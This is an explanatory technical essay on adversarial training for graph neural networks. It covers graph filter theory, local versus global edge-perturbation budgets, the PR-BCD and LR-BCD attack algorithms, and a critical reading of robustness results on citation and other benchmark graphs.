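Gosch and colleagues drew this table for the Karate Club, a small social network, with thicker lines for stronger influence. After adversarial training without a limit per node, almost all the lines between members faded. The drawing shows when a robust graph neural network has stopped using the graph, which may not be clear from accuracy alone.

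But $T$ describes only the graph it comes from. An attacker who adds an edge changes $L$ and all its powers, but not the diffusion weights. A table for the clean graph therefore does not show how much influence a false neighbor would gain.

### Inspecting the weights by frequency

Scores on a graph are low-frequency when linked nodes have similar scores and high-frequency when linked nodes have opposite ones. Any set of scores is a mixture of such patterns. Suppose papers A and B cite only each other, and their own scores are −0.5 and +2. The low-frequency part is their average, +0.75, and the high-frequency part is their deviations from it, −1.25 and +1.25.

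Without self-connections, $L$ swaps the two scores. This keeps their average the same and flips the sign of each score's deviation from it, so one step of diffusion multiplies the average by $\gamma_0 + \gamma_1$ and the deviations by $\gamma_0 - \gamma_1$.

| Weights | Factor for the average | Factor for the deviations | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | 1.0 | −0.6 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
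| (0.6, 0.4) | 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The factors −0.6 and +0.2 are also the attacked node's outputs in the earlier example. That node disagreed with all its neighbors, which is what a high frequency means.

On a larger graph, the patterns are the eigenvectors of $L$, which are sets of scores that $L$ only multiplies by a number $\mu$. Applying $L$ a total of $k$ times multiplies such a pattern by $\mu^k$, so the whole diffusion multiplies it by

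$$g(\mu) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \mu^k.$$

This function is the graph filter. Its value at $\mu = 1$ applies to the smoothest pattern, and its values near $\mu = -1$ apply to the most alternating ones. Researchers usually plot it against $\lambda = 1 - \mu$, which runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 2 for the highest possible one.

A low-pass filter keeps the patterns on which neighbors agree and weakens the rest, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. An MLP treats all frequencies alike, so its filter is flat. Chien and colleagues proved that, on a connected graph, diffusion weights that are never negative and add up to 1 always give a low-pass filter, unless all the weight is on $\gamma_0$. APPNP is therefore low-pass whatever its MLP learns. GPRGNN can also form high-pass filters because its weights can be negative, and in Gosch and colleagues' experiments, which kind it learned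 depended on the attacks used in training.

### Why ChebNetII describes the filter differently

In GPRGNN, changing one diffusion weight bends the filter at almost every frequency. ChebNetII, the other learnable-diffusion network in the main experiments, instead learns the filter's height at $K+1$ chosen frequencies and uses the polynomial that passes through those heights. He, Wei and Wen (2022), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Chebyshev Approximation, Revisited*, built it from Chebyshev polynomials, which start with $T_0(\mu) = 1$ and $T_1(\mu) = \mu$ and continue with $T_k(\mu) = 2\mu\, T_{k-1}(\mu) - T_{k-2}(\mu)$. The filter is

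$$g(\mu) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k T_k(\mu), \qquad w_k = \frac{2}{K+1} \sum_{j=0}^{K} \gamma_j T_k(\mu_j), \qquad \mu_j = \cos\Big(\frac{j + 1/2}{K+1}\,\pi\Big),$$

with $w_0$ halved. Here $\gamma_j$ is no longer the weight of a step but the filter's height at the frequency $\mu_j$.

With $K = 1$, the two chosen frequencies are about +0.71 and −0.71. The filter with step weights (0.6, 0.4) has heights of 0.88 and 0.32 at these frequencies, and the heights define the same straight line as the weights. For a given $K$, weights and heights can express exactly the same polynomials, so any advantage of ChebNetII must come from easier training.

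ChebNet, an earlier network, used Chebyshev polynomials with freely learned coefficients and was less accurate than a GCN on citation graphs. He et al. blamed the polynomials with large $k$, which oscillate rapidly and let the network overfit. In a simplified version of ChebNet, dividing the $k$-th coefficient by $k$ raised accuracy on Cora from 79.3% to 82.7%. Their more systematic remedy is to learn heights instead of coefficients.

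The spacing of the chosen frequencies $\mu_j$ also matters. A high-degree polynomial through equally spaced points can swing wildly near the ends of its range, a problem called the Runge phenomenon. The $\mu_j$ reduce these swings because they lie closer together near the ends. He et al. count this as an advantage over GPRGNN, but GPRGNN does not fit its filter through equally spaced points, so the phenomenon need not affect it.

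### Does a robust filter have to be smooth?

A theory of graph filters gives a reason to distrust this much flexibility. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, studied how far a filter's output can move when the graph changes slightly. Such a change shifts the graph's frequencies. If the filter is steep where a frequency shifts, the output changes a lot, and if it is flat there, little happens. In their model of relative changes, high frequencies can shift the most, so they require the filter $h(\lambda)$ to flatten out as $\lambda$ grows:

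$$|\lambda\, h'(\lambda)| \le C.$$

They call such a filter integral Lipschitz. For a relative change of size $\varepsilon$ in a graph with $N$ nodes, the filter's output moves by at most about

$$2C\,(1 + \delta\sqrt{N})\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\delta$ measures how differently the change and the graph are oriented. A smaller $C$ gives a better guarantee.

*Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also explains the drawback of a flat filter, which is that it can't tell high-frequency patterns apart. GNNs with several layers can partly avoid this problem because the nonlinear functions between layers move some of the information to lower frequencies, where a stable filter can use it. GPRGNN and ChebNetII have no nonlinear function between their diffusion steps, so they can't move information this way once diffusion has begun.

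Gama and colleagues tested the idea on movie ratings, using a graph that linked movies with similar ratings. A GNN trained with a penalty on $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|$ changed its output less than an unpenalized one when the edge weights were distorted or estimated from less data. The two GNNs predicted ratings about equally well on the original graph.

The attacked node in the earlier example fits this theory. The weights (0.2, 0.8) give $C = 1.6$, the weights (0.6, 0.4) give $C = 0.8$, and the smoother filter withstands the attack. But on Citeseer, Gosch and colleagues found that adversarial training with a per-node limit produced a GPRGNN that was more robust than an ordinarily trained one, although its filter was less integral Lipschitz. They write that such a filter "opposes the theoretical stability result" of Gama and colleagues.

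That is too strong, because the theorem only sets an upper limit on the change, so a large $C$ weakens the guarantee without showing that the filter is fragile. For example, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5), which use a node's own score and the scores two steps away, give $C = 2$, the worst value of the three. Yet if the attacker's two false neighbors have no other edges, two steps lead back to the attacked node, and its output stays at +1. Even if each false neighbor has three other neighbors that score −1, the output is +0.25, slightly better than the +0.2 of the smoother filter (0.6, 0.4). *EvenNet*'s filter has the same symmetric shape, keeping both low and high frequencies and suppressing the middle ones, so it isn't flat at the high end either.

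The guarantee is also loose. Gama and colleagues note that $\delta$ can be as large as 8. On a graph the size of Cora, with $C = 1$ and a relative change of 1%, the limit would then be about 8, but two filters of the kind they consider can never differ by more than 2. Their theory covers small changes from measurement error or the passage of time, and they explicitly exclude "crafted attacks". Replacing all of a node's neighbors is a large change for that node, even if it involves few edges.

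The theory is therefore compatible with learned filters working as a defense. Gosch and colleagues compared the shapes of filters from different training runs, which can't show whether the steeper shape caused the robustness. A more direct test would be to add the penalty of Gama and colleagues to adversarial training and measure whether robust accuracy rises or falls.

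## Which edge changes should a model be trained against?

GPRGNN learns how much to rely on a node's neighbors from the attacked graphs it trains on, and the attack budget determines which graphs the attacker can produce. Earlier adversarial training on edges limited only the total number of changes, so the attacker could concentrate all of them on a few nodes.

### A small total can replace whole neighborhoods

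Gosch and colleagues illustrate the problem with Cora ML. They write that a 5% budget allows 798 edge changes, although the average node has 5.68 edges and most nodes have fewer than three.

The figure of 798 counts every edge twice because it comes from the adjacency matrix, where each undirected edge fills two entries. Zügner and colleagues list 2,810 nodes and 7,981 undirected edges for this graph, and 5% of 7,981 is 399. The error does not affect the experiments by Gosch and colleagues, because their budget formula counts each edge once. But it weakens their remark that attackers could commonly change at least 100 times as many edges as the average node has, since the ratio in this example is about 70.

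Even a budget of 399 edge changes lets an attacker replace the entire neighborhoods of about 100 two-edge nodes, because deleting a node's two edges and adding two false ones takes four changes. Spread evenly, the same budget would come to one change for every seven nodes.

Strong attacks spread their edge changes unevenly across nodes. Gosch and colleagues attacked a self-trained GCN on Cora ML with budgets of 10% and 25% and counted the changes at each node whose prediction the attack flipped. They write in the text that a majority of these nodes had more changes than original edges, but in the figure caption they write only "a notable amount".

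Attacks on a single node usually change at most about as many edges as that node has. Attacks on a whole graph had no such limit for each node. Li, Peng and colleagues had tried to impose one by attacking the nodes one after another, which is slow.

### When the edges point to another class

Gosch and colleagues' artificial graphs show how few edge changes it takes to alter a node's most likely class. Each graph has 1,000 nodes and two classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they are not, so each node has about four edges.

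Each neighbor of a known class therefore multiplies the odds of that class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. If a node has two neighbors from its own class and features that favor neither class, the odds are about 18 to 1 for the true class. If an attacker then adds three neighbors from the other class, the odds become 4.2 to 1 for that class, and even a perfect classifier would switch its prediction.

The next table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changes after an attacker adds neighbors from the other class. The rows differ in how informative the features are about a node's class.

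| Best accuracy from features alone | 1 added | 2 added | 3 added | 4 added | As many as the node's edges | Two more than its edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.4% | 9.1 | 25.7 | 46.8 | 66.6 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 83.4% | 4.4 | 14.1 | 28.8 | 47.0 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 92.6% | 1.9 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 25.7 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 99.3% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

In the first row, the edges raise the best possible accuracy from 68.4% to 91.7%. In the last row, they raise it by only half a percentage point. So the graphs where a GNN is most useful are also those where a few false edges most often change the best answer.

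Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its old prediction after edge changes have altered a node's most likely class. An MLP is the extreme case because it ignores edges. With weak features and a budget equal to each node's number of edges, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness under a deliberately mild attack that added neighbors with similar features. Under Nettack, a much stronger attack, the share was 11.4%.

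They also proved that robustness need not reduce accuracy if the definition of robustness accounts for these changes. Under such a definition, the most accurate possible classifier for a newly added node is also the most robust. They assumed that the network can represent this classifier, which a real GNN may not be able to do. Still, the proof is a good argument for excluding graphs from training when their edge changes alter the best answer.

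A false citation, however, does not change what a paper is about, only the best guess from the available data. A defender who expects attackers to rewire whole neighborhoods may well want the model to keep its original answer. On a social network, by contrast, a hijacked account's new connections are real evidence. The right limit on edge changes depends on the application, as Gosch and colleagues also conclude.

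### Searching a sample of node pairs

Whatever limit is set on edge changes, the search for them has to fit in memory. On Pubmed, which has 19,717 nodes, dense PGD takes around 20 GB. For the arXiv graph, the dense adjacency matrix alone would take 114.71 GB, although a list of the existing edges takes only 23.32 MB.

Geisler and colleagues avoided the full matrix with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a sample of pairs at a time:

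1. Draw a random block of $b$ node pairs and set their entries to zero. All other pairs keep their original state.
2. Run the network on the graph with the current fractional changes, and compute the slope of the loss for the pairs in the block only.
3. Take a gradient step, then shift and clip the entries to restore the total budget, as in PGD.
4. Keep the pairs whose entries are above zero and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the entries are above zero, replace the lowest half of the block anyway.
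5. Return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs, refine the last block, and convert its fractions to whole edges.

Memory use, apart from what the network itself needs, grows with $b$ instead of with the square of the number of nodes. The block must be larger than the budget because all the final changes come from it.

Gosch and colleagues used blocks of 500,000 pairs for most graphs, which is about an eighth of the pairs in Cora ML. For arXiv, they used 3 million of about 14 billion pairs. Even if all the pairs in the block were new in each of the 400 rounds, the search would cover only about 8% of arXiv's pairs.

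An attack can succeed without testing every pair of nodes, because it only needs to find enough harmful edges to fill its budget. Geisler and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora ML with a 10% budget and measured 66.2% accuracy under PGD and 64.5% under PR-BCD, so sampling did not weaken the attack. The block size mattered more on larger graphs, but extra rounds could make up for a small block.

PR-BCD and PGD share a more serious weakness. A slope describes the effect of changing one edge while the others stay fixed, and two changes together can have the opposite effect. *EvA* compares PR-BCD with an evolutionary search in attacks on single nodes. PR-BCD did better when the attacker could change only one edge, but the evolutionary search did better with two or more changes. On Cora ML, PR-BCD failed to flip 16 nodes within ten changes, while the evolutionary search failed to flip two. On Pubmed,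 larger blocks and more steps did not noticeably improve PR-BCD.

Training on edge changes found by a stronger search should in principle make a model more robust. *EvA* reports that models trained against its own attack were more robust, but describes the gain as not significant. PR-BCD therefore remains a reasonable choice for training, even if it is too weak to establish a model's worst case.

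*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts the method to multigraphs, in which two nodes can share several edges. On multigraphs, PGD needs a number for every combination of an edge and a node, so the adapted search samples both edges and nodes.

### Concentrating on predictions near a tie

PR-BCD uses the tanh margin, the loss that Geisler and colleagues designed to avoid wasting budget. If $z_{i,c}$ is the network's score for class $c$ at node $i$, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, the loss is

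$$\ell_i = \tanh\Big(\max_{c \ne y_i} z_{i,c} - z_{i,y_i}\Big).$$

It runs from −1 for a confidently correct prediction to +1 for a confidently wrong one. The search follows slopes, so the slope at each node determines how strongly the search directs its budget there. For two classes, the three losses have the following slopes.

| Lead of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Tanh margin |
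|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | drops from 1 to 0 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.42 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy is about 20 times as steep at a lead of −3 as at +3, while the tanh margin is almost flat at both.

The loss could also have a slope of exactly zero for every misclassified node, which seems more efficient. Geisler and colleagues tried this with a version of cross-entropy that leaves out these nodes. It more than tripled the damage from a greedy attack in the best case, but hardly helped PGD.

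The difference arises because the projection keeps lowering any entry that its slope does not push back up. Once a node is misclassified and its slope is zero, the entry for the responsible edge shrinks until the prediction is correct again. The slope then becomes nonzero, the entry grows, and the cycle repeats. Attacks with the Carlini–Wagner loss showed this kind of oscillation.

The tanh margin avoids the cycle because its slope fades gradually after the tie. The search therefore uses a little more budget on a node that has just flipped, only enough to keep it misclassified, and almost stops once the wrong class has a safe lead.

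### A budget for every node

Gosch and colleagues added local budgets to PR-BCD and called the result locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD). The attack can make at most $d/2$ edge changes, rounded down, at a node with $d$ edges, or $d/4$ on the arXiv dataset. The total budget still applies.

With a limit of $d/2$, false neighbors can make up at most a third of a node's neighborhood. The worst case is a node that keeps all $d$ true neighbors and gains $d/2$ false ones.

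Rounding down makes the limit strict for small neighborhoods. A node with two or three edges can have only one of them changed, and a node with one edge can have no changes. On arXiv, the limit rules out direct changes to every node with fewer than four edges. Most nodes in Cora ML have fewer than three edges, so an attacker can make at most one change at each of them, though changes to edges farther away can still affect them indirectly. The local limit may therefore be too tight for a defender who expects a determined attacker, even if the total budget was too loose for these nodes.

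Local budgets also complicate the projection. Each edge change counts against the budgets of two nodes, so subtracting the same amount from every entry no longer works, and finding the nearest vector that respects every limit is slow. LR-BCD instead clips the entries to the range from 0 to 1 and goes through them greedily, from largest to smallest. It keeps each entry that fits within the total budget and the budgets of both nodes, and sets the rest to zero.

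Suppose the total budget is two changes and each of five nodes has a local budget of one. The table compares the two projections after the same gradient step.

| Pair | Entry after the step | PR-BCD | LR-BCD | Reason for the LR-BCD value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.0 | Clipped to 1, which uses up the budgets of nodes 1 and 2 |
| 1–3 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0 | Node 1 has no budget left |
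| 3–4 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.6 | Both nodes have room |
| 2–5 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0 | Node 2 has no budget left |
| 4–5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.3 | Node 4 has 0.4 left and node 5 has 1 |

PR-BCD subtracts 0.28 from every entry and meets the total of two exactly, but the changes at node 1 add up to 1.54. LR-BCD keeps every node within its limit and uses 1.9 of the total. At the end of the attack, LR-BCD goes through the entries again and counts each accepted pair as a whole change, so it needs no random draws. In this example, it makes two changes, at 1–2 and 3–4.

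Sorting is the slowest step and takes $O(b \log b)$ time. A block of 500,000 pairs requires roughly ten million comparisons, which is quick on a modern computer. As in PR-BCD, memory use grows only with $b$, as long as the block is at least as large as the total budget and the number of nodes.

The greedy rule can miss better solutions. Suppose the entries are 0.9 for the pair 1–2, 0.8 for 1–3 and 0.8 for 2–4, again with a local budget of one. The rule accepts 1–2 and then has to reject the other two, although an attacker could have made both changes together.

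Gosch and colleagues consider the rule suitable because LR-BCD did about as much damage as PR-BCD on Cora ML when they removed the local budgets. But this comparison cannot show whether the rule is suitable with local budgets, because accepting one pair can block two better ones only when those budgets apply.

### How the training attack changes the learned weights

Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN against PR-BCD and LR-BCD with a total budget of 20% to see how each attack affects the network. After ordinary training on Citeseer, the network had a low-pass filter. Training with PR-BCD suppressed the weights for odd numbers of steps, which turned it into a high-pass filter. Training with LR-BCD kept the general low-pass shape but used more of the frequency range. The filters for Cora and Cora ML changed in similar ways.

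In the Karate Club drawings, many of the lines that fade when the network is trained without local budgets remain when it is trained with them, so the network trained with local budgets still combines information from connected members. Gosch and colleagues conclude that the network trained without them is very robust but "not a very useful GNN".

The example of a node with two neighbors suggests why the results differ. The node and its true neighbors all score +1, and the diffusion weights start at 0.2 for the node and 0.8 for its neighbors.

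| Attack on the node | Neighbors' average | Output | Neighbors' weight after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No local budget: replace both neighbors with nodes that score −1 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.8 falls to 0.48 |
| Local budget of one: add one neighbor that scores −1 | +0.33 | +0.47 | 0.8 rises to 0.86 |

With a local budget, the true neighbors still outnumber the false one, so the neighbors' average stays positive and training still rewards using it. The weight on the node's own score rises faster, from 0.2 to 0.39, so the network still comes to rely relatively less on the node's neighbors.

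GPRGNN still uses the graph when trained without local budgets, so the claim that it almost ignores the graph is too strong. On unseen nodes in Cora, the network trained with PR-BCD had a clean accuracy of 79.9%, which fell to 66.3% when PR-BCD changed 25% of the edges. Those changes would not have affected a network that ignored the edges. The high-pass filter also implies that at least one diffusion weight is negative, since Chien and colleagues proved that non-negative weights cannot produce such a filter. The network therefore counts some of the scores it receives against a class instead of discarding them, which could help against an attacker who keeps linking nodes from different classes.

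Training with local budgets also doesn't clearly give better protection against attacks that stay within those budgets. On Citeseer, each version of GPRGNN did slightly better against the attack it had trained on. But on Cora, Cora ML and Pubmed, the version trained with PR-BCD was also 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points more accurate under an LR-BCD attack with a 25% budget. These gaps are small compared with the variation across the three splits, so they don't establish that PR-BCD is better either.

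Clean accuracy, by contrast, was higher after training with LR-BCD than with PR-BCD on all four graphs, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. The main reasons to use local budgets are therefore to keep the training graphs plausible and the edges useful. A defender who expects attackers to rewire whole neighborhoods still has reason to train with PR-BCD.

### Memory and time on a large graph

Both attacks make adversarial training possible on graphs that were previously too large for it. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN with LR-BCD on the arXiv graph using less than 20 GB of memory and about 10 seconds per epoch. They estimate that the dense method of Xu and colleagues would need several terabytes.

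Each epoch includes the attacks on the training and validation nodes. The maximum of 3,000 epochs would take a little over eight hours, but training stops earlier if the loss on the attacked validation nodes has not improved for 200 epochs. On the same graph, Geisler and colleagues needed less than two minutes for 500 epochs of ordinary training followed by a 500-step PR-BCD attack. Memory is no longer the main obstacle at this scale, but adversarial training is still far slower than ordinary training.

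## How robust are the retrained models on unseen nodes?

GPRGNN scored almost perfectly on transductive Cora because it had memorized pseudo-labels, so adversarial training should be judged by how well it protects nodes that were absent during training. Gosch and colleagues tested this with a training budget of 20% on most graphs. They used adaptive attacks, each computed against the network under test, and averaged the results over three random splits.

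On Citeseer, a 25% attack budget allows about 90 edge changes against roughly 210 test papers. LR-BCD, the attack that also limits changes at each node, cut an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 45.3%. The accuracy of a GPRGNN that had undergone self-training and adversarial training with the same attack fell only from 73.7% to 70.1%. PR-BCD, which has no limit per node, cut the GCN's accuracy to 38.0% and that of a GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD to 64.3%.

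### Results on seven graphs

The next table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attacks with a 25% budget, both in percent. The GCN was trained normally. GPRGNN was trained with self-training and against the attack named in each column. Its clean accuracy is for the model trained with LR-BCD.

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, LR-BCD | GCN, PR-BCD | GPRGNN, clean | GPRGNN, LR-BCD | GPRGNN, PR-BCD |
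|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 64.3 |
| Cora | 79.9 | 47.9 | 44.1 | 82.4 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| Cora ML | 82.5 | 48.5 | 38.0 | 83.3 | 74.4 | 69.0 |
| Pubmed | 77.4 | 52.8 | 39.3 | 80.5 | 74.7 | 68.8 |
| WikiCS | 74.6 | 35.4 | 30.2 | 73.3 | 62.8 | 54.1 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 | 15.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 28.9 |
| Artificial graph | 62.0 | 45.1 | 47.1 | 85.5 | 67.0 | 60.9 |

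Under attack, the retrained GPRGNN was 14 to 31 points more accurate than the GCN. On Cora ML, LR-BCD lowered the GCN's accuracy by 34.0 points and GPRGNN's by 8.9, which Gosch and colleagues describe as a fourfold increase in robustness.

The gains extended beyond citation graphs to WikiCS, Squirrel and the artificial graph. WikiCS consists of Wikipedia articles on computer science and the hyperlinks between them, and its nodes have far more neighbors than those in the citation graphs. In Squirrel and the artificial graph, linked nodes usually belong to different classes. The result for Squirrel under PR-BCD is very uncertain, with a standard error of 9.1 points. The adversarially trained GPRGNN also had lower clean accuracy on Squirrel, 4.2 points below the GCN's and 2.2 points below that of a GPRGNN with ordinary training.

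A robust GNN is worth using only if it beats an MLP, which ignores the edges. In the artificial graph, the features of the two classes follow overlapping bell curves whose centers are 1.5 standard deviations apart, so an ideal classifier that ignored the edges would be right about 77% of the time. The retrained GPRGNN was right 85.5% of the time on the clean graph, but only 72.1% of the time under an LR-BCD attack with a 10% budget. Even after adversarial training, an attack of that size can make using the edges less accurate than ignoring them.

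Only a rough comparison is possible on the citation graphs, because Kipf and Welling's MLP used different splits and no pseudo-labels. It reached 55.1% on Cora and 71.4% on Pubmed. GPRGNN stayed well above 55.1% on Cora under both attacks. On Pubmed, it stayed above 71.4% under LR-BCD but not under PR-BCD.

### How much came from adversarial training?

The retrained GPRGNN differs from the ordinary GCN in its architecture, its use of pseudo-labels, and its training on attacked graphs. Gosch and colleagues also tested GPRGNN with ordinary training and with self-training alone. The next table uses these results to split its lead over the GCN into three steps, in percentage points, at a 25% attack budget.

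| Graph and attack | Switching to GPRGNN | Adding self-training | Adding adversarial training | Total lead over GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, LR-BCD | 5.5 | 12.9 | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Citeseer, PR-BCD | 7.9 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 26.3 |
| Cora, LR-BCD | 13.8 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 22.1 |
| Cora, PR-BCD | 7.9 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Cora ML, LR-BCD | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 25.9 |
| Cora ML, PR-BCD | 8.6 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 31.0 |
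| Pubmed, LR-BCD | 1.2 | 7.8 | 12.9 | 21.9 |
| Pubmed, PR-BCD | 3.4 | 8.1 | 18.0 | 29.5 |

On Citeseer under LR-BCD, GPRGNN led the GCN by 18.4 points after self-training alone, so adversarial training accounted for only about a quarter of the final lead. It accounted for a third to nearly a half of the lead on Cora ML and about 60% on Pubmed. On Cora, it contributed the least of the three steps.

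Adversarial training also helped less against small attacks. With a 5% budget, it added 0.8 points under LR-BCD on Citeseer, nothing on Cora and 1.3 points on Cora ML. Pubmed was again the exception, with a gain of 6.6 points. On the other three graphs, a defender who expects an attacker to change only a few edges would therefore get most of the available protection from GPRGNN and pseudo-labels, without computing an attack at every training step.

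For the GCN, adversarial training added little at any budget. With 25% of edges changed, it improved on self-training alone by 1.0 to 3.6 points under LR-BCD. Under PR-BCD, the change ranged from a loss of 1.7 points on Citeseer to a gain of 2.4 on Pubmed. This resembles the transductive result for the GCN, although here pseudo-labels can't leak predictions for the test papers.

Small differences in these results should be read with caution, since 6.4 points on Citeseer amount to 13 or 14 papers per split. Gosch and colleagues also report a second LR-BCD experiment on Citeseer with the same training method and a 25% budget, in which the retrained GPRGNN scored 64.6% instead of 70.1%. The ordinary GCN also scored lower, at 41.7%, so the lead was still about 23 points. The overall lead is therefore much more certain than the exact share due to adversarial training.

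### Adversarial training without pseudo-labels

The table adds self-training before adversarial training, so any robustness that either method could have provided counts as a gain from self-training. Testing adversarial training alone would show how much their effects overlap, but Gosch and colleagues report no such test for unseen nodes on these four graphs.

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) includes a test on unseen nodes in Citeseer. When the LR-BCD attack changed 25% of edges, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 45.1% to 53.8%. It raised the accuracy of APPNP, which has fixed diffusion weights, from 56.0% to 57.8%. GPRGNN's gain of 8.7 points is somewhat larger than the 6.4 points that adversarial training added after self-training.

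However, GPRGNN's clean accuracy in this test was only about 59%, compared with 74% for ordinary training in Gosch and colleagues' experiments. The network had evidently trained poorly, and APPNP was more accurate both with and without an attack. Some of the clean results have a standard deviation of exactly zero over ten runs, which suggests that those runs repeated the attack on a single trained network. The test supports the view that GPRGNN benefits more than APPNP, but it is weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

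*EvA* provides a better check, using five splits of Cora ML. It describes adversarial training without mentioning pseudo-labels, so the gains probably come from adversarial training alone. The next table shows GPRGNN's accuracy (%) with a 10% attack budget.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained with LR-BCD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR-BCD | 62.6 | 71.3 | 8.8 |
| PR-BCD | 57.9 | 66.9 | 9.0 |
| Evolutionary search | 42.2 | 56.6 | 14.4 |

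Adversarial training helped most against the evolutionary search, which was not used in training, so the network had learned more than how to resist one search procedure. But the retrained network's accuracy was still about 10 points lower under this search than under PR-BCD. The accuracies that Gosch and colleagues measured with PR-BCD therefore probably overestimate worst-case accuracy, even though their attacks were adaptive.

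A GCN gained less in the same experiments. Adversarial training with PR-BCD raised its accuracy from 58.5% to 64.1% against PR-BCD and from 42.0% to 49.1% against the evolutionary search. These gains are still larger than a GCN's gains from adversarial training after self-training, which fits the idea that the two methods overlap.

### Was the comparison with Soft Median fair?

Gosch and colleagues call adversarial training "a state-of-the-art defense", mainly because the retrained GPRGNN beat Soft Median, an earlier defense by Geisler and colleagues. Soft Median changes how a network combines neighbors. When a false edge connects paper A to paper C in the four-paper example, A has to combine the scores +1, +2 and −9. Their average is −2, which misclassifies A, but their median is +1. A more extreme false score shifts the average further, but the median hardly moves until about half the scores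 are false. Soft Median approximates the median by giving less weight to neighbors far from it, which keeps the calculation smooth enough to train.

On Citeseer with a 25% budget, Soft Median scored 61.5% under LR-BCD and 52.6% under PR-BCD, while the retrained GPRGNN scored 70.1% and 64.3%. But GPRGNN had both self-training and adversarial training, whereas Soft Median had ordinary training. With self-training alone, GPRGNN scored 63.7% and 57.6%, already higher than Soft Median.

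A fair comparison would also train Soft Median with pseudo-labels. Under LR-BCD on Citeseer, self-training raised the accuracy of the five other networks by 1.6 to 12.9 points, including 9.2 points for the GCN. Soft Median trailed by 8.6 points, so a gain as large as the GCN's would have closed the gap.

The lead on Cora ML is harder to explain this way. Self-trained GPRGNN and Soft Median were practically equal there, and adversarial training then put GPRGNN 13.6 points ahead under PR-BCD. Self-training added at most 8.3 points to any network in that test. Adversarial training therefore probably beats Soft Median on Cora ML, but the Citeseer result is inconclusive.

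The attack may make Soft Median look more robust than it is. Soft Median replaces each node's edges with weighted links to at most 64 nodes, chosen by a fixed diffusion, before it combines neighbors. The attack could not compute slopes through the step that discards the other links, so it may have missed some harmful changes. *EvA*'s search does not use slopes, and it did more damage to Soft Median than PR-BCD did. Even so, it had to change at least 20% of the edges to make Soft Median perform worse than an MLP, compared with about 5% for many other networks.

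The second experiment on Citeseer also included GRAND, which trains on random versions of the graph with some nodes' features removed and penalizes predictions that differ between versions. The penalty also covers unlabeled nodes, so GRAND uses them without pseudo-labels.

| Defense on Citeseer | Clean | LR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Median | 72.9 | 62.6 | 57.1 |
| GRAND | 74.6 | 65.7 | 59.7 |
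| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 72.9 | 67.8 | 64.6 |

GRAND came closer to GPRGNN than Soft Median did, trailing it by 4.9 points at the larger budget and 2.1 at the smaller one. On the clean graph, GRAND was 1.7 points more accurate than GPRGNN. GRAND's standard errors were as high as 3.3 points, so the gap at 10% could easily be due to the choice of splits.

### Does flexible diffusion explain the gains?

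Gosch and colleagues attribute GPRGNN's robustness to its learnable weights for neighbors at each distance. The graph attention network (GAT) is a useful test because it is flexible in another way. Instead of weighting distances, it computes a separate weight for each neighbor from the descriptions of the two nodes. In principle, it could learn to discount one suspicious neighbor and keep the others.

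When PR-BCD changed 25% of the edges on Citeseer, GAT trained with PR-BCD was 21.8 points more accurate than the ordinary GCN. GAT's accuracy rose from 35.7% with ordinary training to 48.0% with self-training and 59.8% with self-training and adversarial training combined. Adversarial training added 11.8 points to GAT's accuracy, more than the 6.7 it added to GPRGNN's.

However, PR-BCD seems to be a weak attack on GAT. PR-BCD may make any change that LR-BCD may, so a perfect PR-BCD search would do at least as much damage. Yet the ordinary GAT scored 35.7% under PR-BCD and 29.4% under LR-BCD. The retrained GAT also did worse under LR-BCD, at 55.6%. The lower of the two accuracies is therefore a better estimate of how robust a network is to attacks with a given total budget. The next table gives the lower accuracy for a 25% budget, using whichever training attack led to the better result. All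 the networks except Soft Median had self-training and adversarial training.

| Network | What it can adjust | Citeseer | Cora | Cora ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Nothing | 46.1 | 49.5 | 45.2 | 44.6 |
| APPNP | Nothing | 46.3 | 52.3 | 46.6 | 48.4 |
| GAT | Weight of each neighbor | 55.6 | 53.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 |
| ChebNetII | Weight of each distance | 57.8 | 51.7 | 53.1 | not tested |
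| GPRGNN | Weight of each distance | 64.3 | 66.3 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| Soft Median, ordinary training | Nothing | 52.6 | 54.5 | 55.4 | not tested |

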